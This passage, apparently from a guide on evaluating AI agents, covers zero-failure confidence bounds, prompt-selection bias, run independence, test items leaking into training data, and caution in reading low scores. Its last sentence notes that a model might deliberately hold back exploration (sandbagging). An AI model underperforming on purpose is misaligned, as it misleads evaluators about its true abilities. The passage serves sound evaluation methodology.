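A few runs without a failure are weak evidence that failures are rare. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact calculation for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. If the true rate is π, the probability of seeing no event in n independent cases is (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the result at the 95% level:

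upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent has no suffix failures in 10 runs, the limit is 26%. If it has none in 40 runs, the limit is 7%. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

The one GPT-4 prompt that avoided both kinds of failure in the five-button task had no suffix failures in its first ten runs, but its true rate could still have been one in four. One of the 40 longer runs that followed had a suffix failure, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

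Trying many prompts makes small samples more misleading. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 10%. About seven will show no failures. Reporting one of these as a success would be a mistake, so the chosen prompt needs fresh runs.

Comparing two rates usually takes more runs than putting a bound on one. If shortening the horizon lowers an agent's probability of playing B from 0.6 to 0.5, the evaluator needs nearly 400 choices at each horizon to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Ten or twenty runs could be enough to detect the much larger changes in the first table, but few trained agents will show changes as clear as those of the invented agents.

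The runs also have to be independent. With the noise off, an agent given the same history a hundred times should make the same choice every time, which amounts to one observation, so the evaluator has to vary the rewards, the names or the earlier results. Even many runs support a conclusion only about the kinds of task tested.

### Familiar tasks and low scores

Test tasks that resemble the training data can make a narrow habit look like a general ability. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward in a square room, but placed the reward only in the southern part. In tests, the agent collected the reward with probability 0.965 when it was in the south and 0.230 when it was in the north.

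Evaluators often don't know what a language model's training data contained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists test items in the training data among the main limits of behavioural evaluation. Bandits and the Horizon Task appear in many published papers, so a model's training data may describe how a good player behaves in them. Changing the names and cover story helps, but leaves the task's structure intact. It is safer to change something that alters the right choice, such as whether the agent will see the results.

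Low scores need the same caution. Cherep and colleagues, drawing on the study of animal behaviour, note that failing to detect an ability does not establish its absence. An agent that never tries machine B may have misread the instructions or lost track of its history. A model might also hold back exploration deliberately, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes.
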